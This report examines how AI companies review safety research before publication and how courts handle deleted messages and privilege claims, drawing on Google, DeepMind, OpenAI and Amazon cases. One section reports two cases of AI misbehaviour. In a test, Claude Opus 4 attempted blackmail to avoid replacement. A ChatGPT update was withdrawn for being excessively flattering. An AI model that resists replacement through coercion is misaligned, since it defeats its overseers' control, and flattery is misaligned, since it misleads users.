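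Like the first part of this, Sattizahn's account describes lawyers deciding which questions researchers could ask. But Kessler made her findings after a nine-month trial and described a scheme that several companies had carried on for decades. Williams found only probable cause, based on four documents written over eight months at one company, and Kang found that Meta had kept the earlier drafts.

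## Company review of AI research before publication

Meta's lawyers edited slides and studies meant mainly for colleagues. When researchers at an AI developer want to publish, managers, policy staff and communications staff may also ask for changes. This review mostly affects what the public learns about a risk. The test logs and earlier drafts usually stay in the company's files, and a court can still order their disclosure.

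### From draft to release

Suppose the engineer and her colleague decide to publish a paper on the missing drug warnings. Researchers at Google and its AI lab, Google DeepMind, have told reporters about many of the obstacles such a paper might face.

Review can begin before a study does, and if reviewers talk researchers out of the study, there will be no findings to publish. In 2020 Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or categorizations of race, according to Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020).

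Reviewers check each draft for trade secrets. A paper on a sensitive subject may then go to more reviewers, who can ask for cuts or new wording, and the authors may have to persuade several people that it is worth publishing. The company can hold an approved paper for months, and may have replaced the chatbot it describes by the time it comes out. A senior manager can also step in just before release. The company can also ask for its name to be removed from the paper, so that the published finding looks less like something the company knew.

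### Reasons for changing a paper

A reviewer worried about trade secrets might cut the explanation of how the developer trained the chatbot. If long conversations also weakened the chatbot's refusal to help with weapons, a reviewer worried about misuse might hold the paper until engineers have fixed the fault. A reviewer concerned about quality could ask for more tests or a narrower claim, because the colleague tested only one pair of medicines.

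Unlike these concerns, legal exposure is a reason to remove the figure of 31 failures in 500 conversations. Once the figure is published, an injured user's lawyer can quote it in the first court filing without waiting for discovery. A company could also remove it to protect its reputation, even if nobody was likely to sue.

The change a reviewer requests is often better evidence of their motive than the reason they give. A lawyer's involvement does not by itself show that the company feared litigation, because lawyers also protect trade secrets and check that authors use legal terms correctly.

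### Google's "sensitive topics" review

The best-documented case is Google's. In December 2020, Reuters revealed that the company had added a round of review for papers on "sensitive topics" (report reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'*, 2020). The topics included bias in Google's own services, China, COVID-19, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light.

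One of the papers was about recommendation systems like YouTube's. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone," adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Hasnain's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* quotes Reuters' comparison of the draft with the published version. In the draft, the authors raised concerns that the technology could promote disinformation, unfair results and "insufficient diversity of content." In the published version, they wrote instead that such systems could promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. That version also left out the credit to Google's researchers, and Reuters could not determine why.

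*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, another of the three papers, showed that a language model can repeat passages from its training text, including personal information. In February 2021 Reuters reported on an internal email in which Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, said Google's lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks." He said the lawyers had also told him and his co-authors to delete references to Google technology and the finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content.

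Google denied that its lawyers were trying to control the paper's tone. It told Reuters that it did not object to the subject, but that the authors had used some legal terms inaccurately. This could explain the removal of "breach," another word Carlini listed, because it has a legal meaning, but it is a poor explanation for replacing "dangers."

The paper kept its main result, that 604 of 1,800 candidate passages extracted from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, were memorized. But if Carlini's account is right, the lawyers not only softened the language but also removed a finding that copyright owners could have used. Nobody has suggested that the lawyers altered the underlying data.

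Jeff Dean, who led Google's research division, later told staff that the review process had been confusing, and another executive said most papers would not need extra vetting.

### The dispute over Timnit Gebru's paper

Three weeks before the first Reuters report, Google parted with Timnit Gebru, co-leader of its Ethical AI team. Google drew criticism for allegedly firing her, according to TechRadar's *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI*. Gebru had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with colleagues and academics. They argued that large language models consume a lot of energy, absorb prejudice from their training text and can mislead people with fluent writing.

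According to Gebru, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had criticized it and why, and set conditions for staying at the company. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her.

Dean explained the decision in an email to staff. He wrote that the authors had submitted the paper for review a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and that they had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, replied publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

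Dean's criticism of the paper may have been fair. Removing employees' names would not have filled the gaps he described, although a company can reasonably refuse to be associated with work it considers weak. Le Roux's experience suggests Google did not apply the same standard to everyone, but he was only one researcher.

The paper appeared in March 2021 with Gebru's name on it. It drew mostly on published research, so Google had no secret test result to change. Public accounts of the dispute describe managers making the decisions and do not show that lawyers did.

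In 2022, DeepMind researcher Marcus Hutter co-wrote a paper on how advanced AI could end humanity, and DeepMind objected to the use of its name. It told Vice that it was not involved in the paper and that many of its staff also did separate research at universities. Hutter was a professor at the Australian National University, and one of his co-authors also asked for a correction. Both facts support DeepMind's account. DeepMind declined to say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

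### Tighter rules at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* cited seven current and former scientists in reporting that Google DeepMind had made research harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who could not imagine the lab publishing the transformer papers today. Google's competitors went on to use the design described in those papers, which underlies most modern language models.

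An embargo on new techniques protects trade secrets and has little to do with lawsuits. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing weaker performance by Google's models. If that is true, competition alone could still explain it, since customers compare models.

DeepMind had also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which suggests that it was not concerned only with hiding its own faults. One employee told the *Financial Times* that the lab had worried about appearing to retaliate against a competitor.

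DeepMind replied that its policy changes would still let its teams publish. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers on security vulnerabilities and said it gave affected companies time to fix flaws before publication. The scientists complained about blocked and delayed papers, but they did not accuse anyone of altering results inside the lab. The reporting did not show that lawyers had made the decisions.

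The rules may have made it harder for DeepMind to attract and keep staff. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the lab was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12. Zeki, the firm that collected the figures, suggested that the publication rules had made DeepMind less attractive to people who care about research. The decline coincided with the new rules, but competitors were also recruiting heavily, so the figures cannot show how much the rules contributed.

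Safety reports can also come out after people have started using a system. Fortune (2025) found in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Google called the release experimental and published a report later that month. OpenAI had released Deep Research weeks before publishing the tool's safety report. Slow paperwork would explain these delays as well as legal caution would.

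### Departures from OpenAI's economic research team

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. Four anonymous sources told *WIRED* about the change and said it had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. One of those who left, Tom Cunningham, warned colleagues in a parting message that the team was drifting toward advocacy.

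OpenAI responded that it had only expanded the team's scope. Particle's *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits* reports that the company also defended its economists' work as rigorous. According to the same article, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon wrote in a memo after Cunningham left that OpenAI should build solutions as well as identify problems.

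Kwon's memo could be read as a request for more research or for less criticism. He had been OpenAI's general counsel, but the memo dealt with the company's role in the world, not legal risk. The sources described reluctance to publish, but their claims do not show that anyone changed a result. The research concerned jobs and the economy, and a pessimistic forecast about those is unlikely to help an injured user in court.

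When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that so many people now reviewed the company's publications, from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. He had led the AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI. His complaint is more credible because he thought some limits were reasonable and had helped write several versions of the company's policy. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI disbanded his team and moved its staff elsewhere.

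### Limits on talking about extinction

A company can approve a technical paper and still restrict what its authors say in interviews. In 2026 the technology news site The Decoder reported that a former DeepMind communications officer had described limits on public discussion of extinction risk. Communications staff are well placed to know about such limits, but this is one person's account, and it concerns public statements rather than the content of research.

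DeepMind does discuss existential risk publicly. In April 2025 it published a 145-page paper that named threats that could "permanently destroy humanity" (Nolan, 2025). In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, its chief AI readiness officer, said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk" (Fortune, 2026). But Ibrahim is an executive, and the company had time to plan both statements. They don't rule out tighter limits on junior researchers who want to say something alarming on a podcast.

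DeepMind staff contracts contained a stronger restriction, a promise never to disparage Google, even after leaving. Employees began petitioning against it in 2026. Google told *The Washington Post* that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google had removed the clause from new contracts but not from old ones. An executive then gave the company's UK staff the same assurance, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026).

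Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that one employee argued the purpose of an unenforceable clause is "to basically intimidate people." For years, DeepMind's staff had a contractual reason to say nothing. If the clause did intimidate them, it also makes the history of publication review harder to reconstruct, because most of what outsiders know about that history comes from anonymous staff and people who quit.

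Anthropic employees have been far blunter in public. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives," Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that this happened weeks before Anthropic was due to go public, a time when most companies are especially careful about what employees say.

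Hubinger's post is good evidence that Anthropic's staff can discuss the largest risks, but weaker evidence that they can publish specific faults. A general warning that AI might kill everyone would be of little use in court to the user who took the two medicines.

### Company and independent research compared

If review removes unwelcome results, research by companies should differ from research by outsiders. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, tested part of this idea for AI. They identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They then compared the work of five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with that of six US universities.

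The companies increasingly focused their research on aligning and testing models before release. Their attention to problems that appear once people use a model, such as bias, declined. The researchers also found large gaps in work on health care, persuasion, addictive features and copyright.

This pattern would be expected if companies feared litigation, since injured people sue over products in use. But companies may also study alignment because they think it matters most, or because their researchers enjoy it. The study compared papers' topics, not their findings, so it cannot show whether a company and a university would report different failure rates for the same chatbot.

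Studies in other industries have compared the findings of authors with and without industry ties, though these are only analogies for AI research. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on passive smoking. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful. Only 10 of the other 75 did. The comparison does not show how the industry produced this gap. Companies may have edited the articles or hired people who already agreed with them.

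Erick Turner and colleagues came closer to measuring what readers never saw. In a 2008 study of antidepressants, they used files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which receives the results of drug trials whether or not anyone publishes them. They then looked for each trial in medical journals:

| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's judgment | Not published |
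|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but the FDA judged that 51% had. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether drug companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Nobody can yet repeat this study for AI, because no regulator holds a complete list of the safety tests that developers run. Outside researchers can test a chatbot, although some evaluators need the developer's approval before they publish. If their results differ from the developer's, the difference would be worth investigating, but it could come from a different version of the model or different questions.

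### Damaging findings that developers published

AI developers do publish results that make them look bad. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a report describing a test in which the model learned that an engineer planned to replace it and was having an affair. The model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the replacement was said to share its values. The result was likely to draw bad press, and Anthropic could have left the test out without outsiders knowing.

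The same month, OpenAI explained why it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. It disclosed that some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off before the launch, but managers released it because other tests and early users' reactions were positive. OpenAI called that the wrong decision. In the chatbot example, a similar disclosure would be publishing part of the launch minutes.

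In August 2025, OpenAI also acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, which was almost exactly the fault the engineer had found. It did so on the day the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

These cases show that developers do not always suppress bad news. They are weaker evidence of how developers handle the findings that would cost them most in court. The engineer in Anthropic's case was fictional, so nobody had been hurt. Users had noticed ChatGPT's flattery before OpenAI explained it, although they could not have known about the testers' doubts. OpenAI's statement about long conversations gave no failure rate and did not indicate how long the company had known about the problem.

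OpenAI's account of the flattery is the hardest to explain if companies decide what to publish on legal grounds alone, because the company admitted in it that managers had overruled a warning. OpenAI may have judged that winning back users' trust with an honest explanation was worth the added legal risk. Developers also gain from publishing tests like Anthropic's, which help other researchers and build a reputation for candor.

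The number of damaging findings a developer publishes is a poor measure of its openness. If two developers each published four in a year, but one had five to report and the other had forty, their public records would look equally frank. A reader would need their internal test logs to tell them apart.

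## Disappearing messages and unrecorded channels

If a developer's employees discussed test results in disappearing messages, someone who later obtained the test logs would not learn how they reacted. An engineer's message saying "Somebody is going to get hurt" would be deleted automatically by the next day if her company had set its chat system to erase messages after 24 hours, even if she didn't know about the setting.

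She could also message her colleague from her own phone, using an app the company does not archive. This is called off-channel messaging. Apps such as Signal also offer ephemeral messaging, in which a timer deletes each message from every phone in the conversation. Or she could call him or wait for a meeting where nobody takes minutes. People do all of these things for ordinary reasons such as speed, privacy and fear of hackers, so a missing conversation does not show that anyone was hiding something.

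### When a company must stop deleting

A US company may generally delete internal messages until it can reasonably expect a lawsuit or investigation in which they would matter, unless a specific law requires it to keep them. The duty to preserve messages after that point comes from court decisions. Grimm (2015) notes that the federal rule on lost electronic evidence leaves this duty in place and does not create a new one. A letter from an injured user's lawyer triggers the duty, but a vague sense that a product might one day hurt someone usually does not.

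The company should then issue a litigation hold. Its lawyers work out who may have relevant material, tell those people in writing to keep it, and have the IT department switch off automatic deletion on their accounts. They also need to ask about personal phones, which the IT department may not control.

In the chatbot example, a 24-hour deletion setting would have erased the engineer's message weeks before anyone was injured, and this would probably have been lawful. It might not have been if other users had already sued the developer over the chatbot's medical advice, because the duty to preserve could then have covered new evidence of the same fault.

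A company's privilege claims can also reveal when it began to expect a lawsuit. A developer that claims work-product protection for tests in March, for example, can hardly say that it foresaw no lawsuit until June. Texas made a similar argument in its advertising case against Google. According to Edelman's *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*, the state pointed out that Google had claimed privilege over advertising documents from as early as 2006 and had specifically anticipated litigation by 2013.

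Courts can find that the duty to preserve messages began before a company issued a litigation hold. In May 2026 a Delaware judge ruled on Signal messages that the controlling stockholder and senior officers of World Wrestling Entertainment had deleted around the time of its merger. The judge held that lawsuits over mergers are so common that sophisticated parties should expect them, as Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and colleagues explain in *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages*. A court might apply the same reasoning to an AI developer that users sue regularly.

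### What Rule 37(e) requires

Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about how to treat a party that had lost electronic evidence. The rulemakers' commentary, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, blamed these differences for excessive spending on preservation. The current version of Rule 37(e) sets out what a judge has to find before doing anything about the loss:

1. The party should have preserved the information because it anticipated litigation.
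2. It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
3. Nobody can restore the information or replace it from another source.

If the loss also hurts the other side's case, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm, such as letting lawyers question witnesses about the deletion. Severe measures require a further finding that the party acted with intent to deprive its opponent of the information, and even gross carelessness does not meet that standard. With that finding, the judge may presume that the lost messages were unfavorable, tell jurors that they may or must presume this, or end the case in the opponent's favor. Judges cannot get around these limits by using their inherent powers or state law, according to *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal *Judicature*.

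Intent is hard to prove when a setting chosen long before the dispute deletes the messages. In a case involving the grocery chain Albertsons, the court refused the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) an adverse inference, the presumption that lost evidence was harmful to the party that lost it, because the agency had not shown that executives deleted texts to keep the FTC from seeing them. Wilson Sonsini reports that the court instead said it would treat the witnesses' claims about those texts "with skepticism."

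In September 2026, a federal judge found intent to destroy evidence in a lawsuit over FEMA, the US disaster agency. Karen Evans, its former acting head, had shortened the deletion timer on a Signal chat after the plaintiffs named her as a defendant, as Burris reports in *Trump officials caught 'intentionally destroying' evidence during court battle*. Intent is much harder to prove when an executive simply leaves an old timer running.

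### Google's chats with history off

The most closely examined deletion setting was the "history" button in Google's internal chat system. According to the Justice Department, Google generally kept chats for 30 days to 18 months if history was on, and permanently deleted them after 24 hours if it was off. History was off by default in every one-on-one chat.

Edelman, a longtime critic of Google, traces the practice to a 2008 memo. In it, Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, asked employees to think twice before writing about "hot topics" and announced that Google would keep instant messages for less time. The training that taught employees to word emails carefully also described off-the-record chat as better than email, because Google did not retain the chats.

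When Google issued a litigation hold, it left the employees concerned to decide, chat by chat, whether a conversation was relevant, rather than switching history on for them. Texas says that Google did not tell them to turn history on for relevant conversations until October 2021, and that 61 of the 202 employees whose files mattered to the case received no hold until 2022. The state had first formally demanded information in September 2019.

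Using message logs that Google had produced, an expert for the plaintiffs calculated that at least 18,566 of 21,269 messages, or 87%, were gone. He also found that no employee in the logs had personally switched history on. These figures come from one side and cover a limited period, but they suggest that asking employees to preserve evidence one conversation at a time hardly works.

The missing chats were probably also more sensitive than the ones that survived. Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in United States v. Google (Search)* quotes an internal Google analysis that found a "higher likelihood that sensitive information is being discussed" when history was off. If employees at an AI developer behaved the same way, its surviving chats would contain many routine test results but few of the arguments about dangerous ones. Google's default presumably also erased private chats among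 its own AI researchers, although the antitrust courts had no reason to look into those.

### Three judges, one set of chats

Judges in three antitrust cases against Google considered the deletions. Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued over the company's app store, and the Justice Department sued over search and then advertising technology.

| Case | Who decided liability | Judge's view of the lost chats | Consequence |
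|---|---|---|---|
| Epic (2023) | Jury | Intentional failure to preserve evidence | Jurors could infer that the chats were unfavorable to Google |
| Search (2024) | Judge Amit Mehta | Failure might warrant sanctions | None |
| Advertising (2025) | Judge Leonie Brinkema | Conduct "may well be sanctionable" | None |

Judge James Donato went furthest in the Epic case. He held a hearing with witnesses, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2024) later wrote that he found Google had "willfully failed" to preserve relevant business communications. He chose a permissive instruction, which jurors were free to ignore. They found for Epic, but nobody knows how much the instruction influenced them.

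Mehta spent only three pages of his 286-page ruling on the issue, according to BakerHostetler's *Antitrust Sanctions* (2024). He was "taken aback" by how far Google went to avoid creating a paper trail, the ABA Journal reported, but saw no need for sanctions because he could rule on liability without them. He added that his decision not to impose sanctions did not exonerate Google, and that a company that relies on its employees to identify and preserve evidence does so "at its own peril" (Deccan Herald, 2024).

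Brinkema reasoned similarly. She condemned Google's "systemic disregard" of the evidence rules, as IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google* (2025) reports, but thought sanctions unnecessary because the government had won on the evidence it had. That reason does not cover the one claim she dismissed, about the tools that advertisers use. But Bloomberg Government's *Google Illegally Monopolized Ad Tech Markets, Judge Says* says that part of the ruling rested on the choices open to advertisers, so Google's internal chats might not have changed it.

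Courts use an adverse inference to make up for missing evidence, so a judge who has already found against the company on other evidence doesn't need one. Plaintiffs with weak evidence need the inference most, but they will often struggle to show that the lost messages mattered. Unlike the Justice Department, which could win without the chats, the injured chatbot user might lose for lack of the engineer's message and never learn that it had existed.

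The earlier model of a written warning also suggests that an adverse inference is a weak deterrent. In that model, if the company did not intend to fix a fault, its expected liability was $12 million with a written warning and $3 million without one. If the company unlawfully deletes the warning and there is a 20% chance that a court responds with an inference that helps the plaintiff as much as the message would have, the expected liability is $4.8 million, which is $7.2 million less than if the company had kept the warning. Even if the inference were certain, the expected liability would be $12 million, the same as if the company had obeyed the law. Deletion would leave the company worse off only if jurors imagined something more damaging than the real message or the court added a separate punishment.

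The Delaware judge in the wrestling case came closer to doing that. He presumed several disputed facts to be true and required the defendants to disprove them by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than usual in civil cases. He could do this because he found that the defendants had been at least reckless, whereas a federal judge would have needed to find intent.

### Amazon executives on Signal

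In January 2024 the Justice Department's antitrust division and the FTC revised the standard letters and document demands they send to companies under investigation to expressly cover chat tools and ephemeral messages. The agencies said this clarified existing duties and warned that companies could face obstruction charges. Neither agency appears to have withdrawn the language as of December 2026. But a company receives such a letter only after an investigation begins, so the change does little to preserve an AI developer's everyday safety discussions.

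In its antitrust case against Amazon, the FTC (2024) alleged that founder Jeff Bezos and other executives had discussed "sensitive business matters, including antitrust," on Signal and had let messages disappear even after Amazon knew about the investigation. *Amazon’s Jeff Bezos, Andy Jassy deleted chats amid FTC antitrust probe* (The Star, 2024) reports that the alleged conduct ran from April 2019 to May 2022 and involved Jassy, now the chief executive. The FTC also said that Amazon took more than 15 months to tell employees to preserve their Signal messages.

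Amazon called the claims "baseless." It said it had voluntarily told the FTC about Signal, collected the conversations that remained on employees' phones, and handed over 1.7 million documents. It also argued that there was no evidence of anyone using Signal to discuss the practices at issue. The FTC's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion to Compel Documents Related to Spoliation* (2024) dismissed that argument as unbelievable, though neither side can show what the missing messages contained.

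Security is an innocent explanation for using the app. Executives turned to the app after Bezos disclosed in 2019 that someone had hacked his phone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon’s Bezos, Jassy Deleted Chats Despite FTC Antitrust Probe*. Security could explain the timer as well as the encryption, since a hacker cannot steal a deleted message, but it would not excuse leaving the timer on once the company had a duty to preserve evidence.

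In early 2026 the FTC asked the court to assume the lost chats would have shown that Amazon's pricing rules were anticompetitive, Koenig reported in *FTC Says Bezos, Amazon Execs Hid Evidence Via Signal App* (2026). The agency and several states also accused Amazon of deliberately deleting "raw" notes of business meetings for years, according to MLex's *US FTC, states move for spoliation sanctions in Amazon antitrust case* (2026). Amazon called the accusations "reckless," Law360 reported.

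Judge John Chun granted part of the request under seal in April, according to MLex's *US FTC partially wins bid for spoliation sanctions against Amazon* (2026). In an order made public in May, he found it "more likely than not that Amazon spoliated at least some evidence" but declined for now to impose the sanctions the FTC wanted, according to Wilts's *Judge says Amazon likely spoliated evidence but denies US FTC sanctions bid* (2026). He may return to the question, since the trial is not due to start until late March 2027 and may be delayed further, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

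### Fines for off-channel messages in finance

Financial regulators have collected far more money over missing messages than antitrust plaintiffs have, because the duty they enforce is much simpler. Under Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules, a broker must keep communications about its business for at least three years, whether or not it expects a lawsuit. Investment advisers have a similar but narrower duty. A firm breaks the rule if its bankers discuss a deal on WhatsApp and it keeps no copy. The SEC doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to hide anything or that the messages mattered.

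Starting in fiscal year 2022, the SEC brought 95 such actions and imposed $2.3 billion in penalties, according to Patterson Belknap's *SEC Enforcement Results for FY 2025*. That averages about $24 million per action. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, brought parallel cases under its own rules and had imposed more than $1 billion in penalties by the end of 2023.

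Firms usually settled, typically admitting the facts, paying a penalty and agreeing to a compliance review, often by an outside consultant. In one late round, 12 firms paid a total of $63.1 million for failing to preserve messages and to supervise the employees who sent them, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC Fines 12 Firms $63.1 Million in New Off‑Channel Communications Settlements*. An SEC official quoted by Carlton Fields listed six factors that determined the size of a penalty, including the firm's size and the number of people and messages involved. Reporting the violation voluntarily mattered most. In a round against more than two dozen firms, the three that had reported themselves received much lower penalties, according to A-Team Insight.

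The SEC's policy changed with its leadership in 2025. According to AltsWire, the new leaders argue that these cases identified no direct harm to investors and were a "misallocation of commission resources." But the agency has not undone the earlier cases. Holland & Knight (2025) reports that it declined requests from several firms to soften their settlements to match the better terms that others had obtained later. The duty to keep messages remains in force.

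Some AI laws require particular records, but US law does not generally require AI developers to keep what their employees say to one another about safety. A broker could owe a fine if an employee sent a client's order by Signal, even if the trade went perfectly. When an engineer at an AI company sends a warning about a chatbot by Signal, the company has usually broken no law unless it already expected a lawsuit or investigation.

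Lawmakers could extend the brokers' rule to AI developers, but it would be harder to apply. A broker's business messages include orders and advice that customers may later dispute, and the regulator can define fairly clearly which messages the rule covers. Safety discussions at an AI developer take place in code reviews, test logs and lunchtime conversations, so a rule that covered all of them would be expensive and intrusive. A narrower rule, covering messages about a decision to release a model, would include the conversations that matter most in the chatbot example.

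### Better records or quieter ones

The totals for cases and fines do not show whether enforcement improved anyone's records. The SEC repeatedly found "pervasive" use of unapproved apps, but employees sent many of those messages before their firms had seen competitors punished. The later fall in cases reflects the change of policy at least as much as any change in behavior. A fair test would compare how much business employees discussed on archived channels before and after the fines, but nobody kept the messages needed to settle the question.

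The Google litigation offers some evidence that companies that fear lawsuits move discussion to unrecorded channels. Mehta observed that the search case lacked the "nakedly anticompetitive communications" that had hurt Microsoft in its antitrust trial, and he concluded that Google had learned from such cases to write fewer emails that could be used against it. Google may instead have had fewer incriminating plans to write about. But its training steered sensitive conversations from email to chat, so at least some of the missing discussion probably took place in chats that Google did not keep.

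Legal pressure can also lead companies to keep more records. The Justice Department (2023) says Google stopped deleting the disputed chats just before the department moved for sanctions, after nearly four years of daily deletion. That made later chats available as evidence, but it also gave employees who wanted privacy a reason to stop using chat.

None of these rules covers calls or unminuted meetings. Rule 37(e) covers electronic information that once existed, and the brokers' rule mostly covers written messages. If Amazon did delete raw meeting notes while under a duty to keep them, it may face a penalty that it would have avoided by taking no notes. If the engineer's manager had taught her to call instead of write, the chatbot's developer could preserve every message its employees sent and still have no record of her warning.

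## Court rulings on privilege claims by AI developers and other technology companies

A company that preserves every message its employees write can still withhold many of them from its opponents in a lawsuit by claiming privilege. The copyright litigation against OpenAI has tested an AI developer's privilege claims in unusual detail. Authors and news publishers accuse the company of training its models on their work without permission. The plaintiffs sought evidence about books, but some of the disputed messages concerned the safety of OpenAI's models.

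In April 2025 a judicial panel brought twelve of the lawsuits together in New York, according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. Judge Sidney Stein oversees them, and Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence. Stein can set aside those rulings only if they are clearly erroneous or contrary to law.

### Slack messages about model safety

Wang privately read 20 documents that OpenAI had withheld or redacted. On October 1, 2025, she rejected its claims over most of them, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). The documents included Slack messages about "model safety and training" and about "technical issues" and risks with certain models. Favro, in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information*, describes how she sorted them:

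| What the messages contained | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Employees considering not following legal advice, without saying what it was | Not privileged |
| Employees asking whether lawyers had answered a legal question, without saying what it was | Not privileged |
| Employees discussing technical issues and risks, with no legal advice | Not privileged |
| Lawyers' "legal concerns" about model safety and training | Privileged |
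| Lawyers' earlier advice on technical issues and risks | Privileged |

The result depended on whether a message revealed the advice itself. Suppose the chatbot engineer had written, "Legal wants changes to the drug warnings, but I think we should ignore them." By Wang's reasoning, the injured user's lawyer could read that message. But if the engineer had written, "Legal thinks we'll be liable if we launch without the warning," the company could black it out.

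The user's lawyer would then know that an employee had considered ignoring the company's lawyers, but not whether those lawyers had asked for something minor, such as a larger font, or something major, such as a delayed launch. Such partial disclosure can make a company look worse than it was. The company could correct the impression by revealing the advice, but it would risk waiving privilege more widely. The OpenAI messages are similarly ambiguous, since someone can consider ignoring advice and then follow it.

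The document that most resembled a red-team report was a spreadsheet of prompts and the model's outputs. OpenAI said its lawyers had advised employees to work together on copyright compliance, and that the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice. Wang ruled that it was a business document, with no privilege label or comments from in-house lawyers. Two entries suggested that someone contact a lawyer, but Wang found that this was not enough to make the spreadsheet privileged.

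Workday's lawyers, by contrast, had selected its bias-testing data themselves, so a developer that wants to protect red-team results probably needs lawyers to do more than suggest the project. Favro recommends labeling such documents and adding a sentence that explains their legal purpose. This could help a judge recognize a real request for advice, but an employee could add the same sentence to an ordinary test report.

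On its general counsel's instructions, OpenAI had also set up a Slack channel for legal questions. Wang refused to treat the whole channel as privileged and assessed each message separately.

OpenAI had also withheld an entire conversation in which employees discussed deleting material obtained from Library Genesis (LibGen), a website that hosts pirated books. *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), a post on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, quotes Wang's finding that most of the messages were "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice." Jason Kwon, the only lawyer who took part, only renamed the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear," and Wang held that the name change was not privileged either. The new name revealed less about the channel's subject, but that does not prove why Kwon chose it.

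### Why OpenAI deleted two book datasets

The plaintiffs in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* also wanted to know what OpenAI's lawyers had said about the deletion of two training datasets. According to Stein (2026), an OpenAI employee downloaded books from LibGen in 2018, and the company used them to create the datasets, Books1 and Books2, for training GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It deleted both in mid-2022. In March 2024, OpenAI's lawyers told the plaintiffs that it had done so "due to their non-use," and repeated this to the court in April.

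OpenAI then became less forthcoming:

- In January 2025 Michael Trinh, one of its in-house lawyers, testified that lawyers had been involved in the decision. OpenAI's counsel stopped him from saying more.
- In May the company said it would not block questions about non-use.
- In June, three days after the plaintiffs gave notice that they would ask a witness about every reason for the deletion, OpenAI replaced its 2024 letters with versions that left out non-use.
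- In July its counsel told Trinh not to answer a question about nonprivileged facts. Five days later, OpenAI wrote that it did not believe there were any nonprivileged reasons.

In *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection* (2025), the plaintiffs counted five inconsistent positions taken by OpenAI. They also said that the two training datasets OpenAI deleted were still in use at the time, and that it had never deleted any others. OpenAI (2025) said it had stopped training models on the two datasets before deleting them, and that it deleted them a full year before anyone sued over its training on books.

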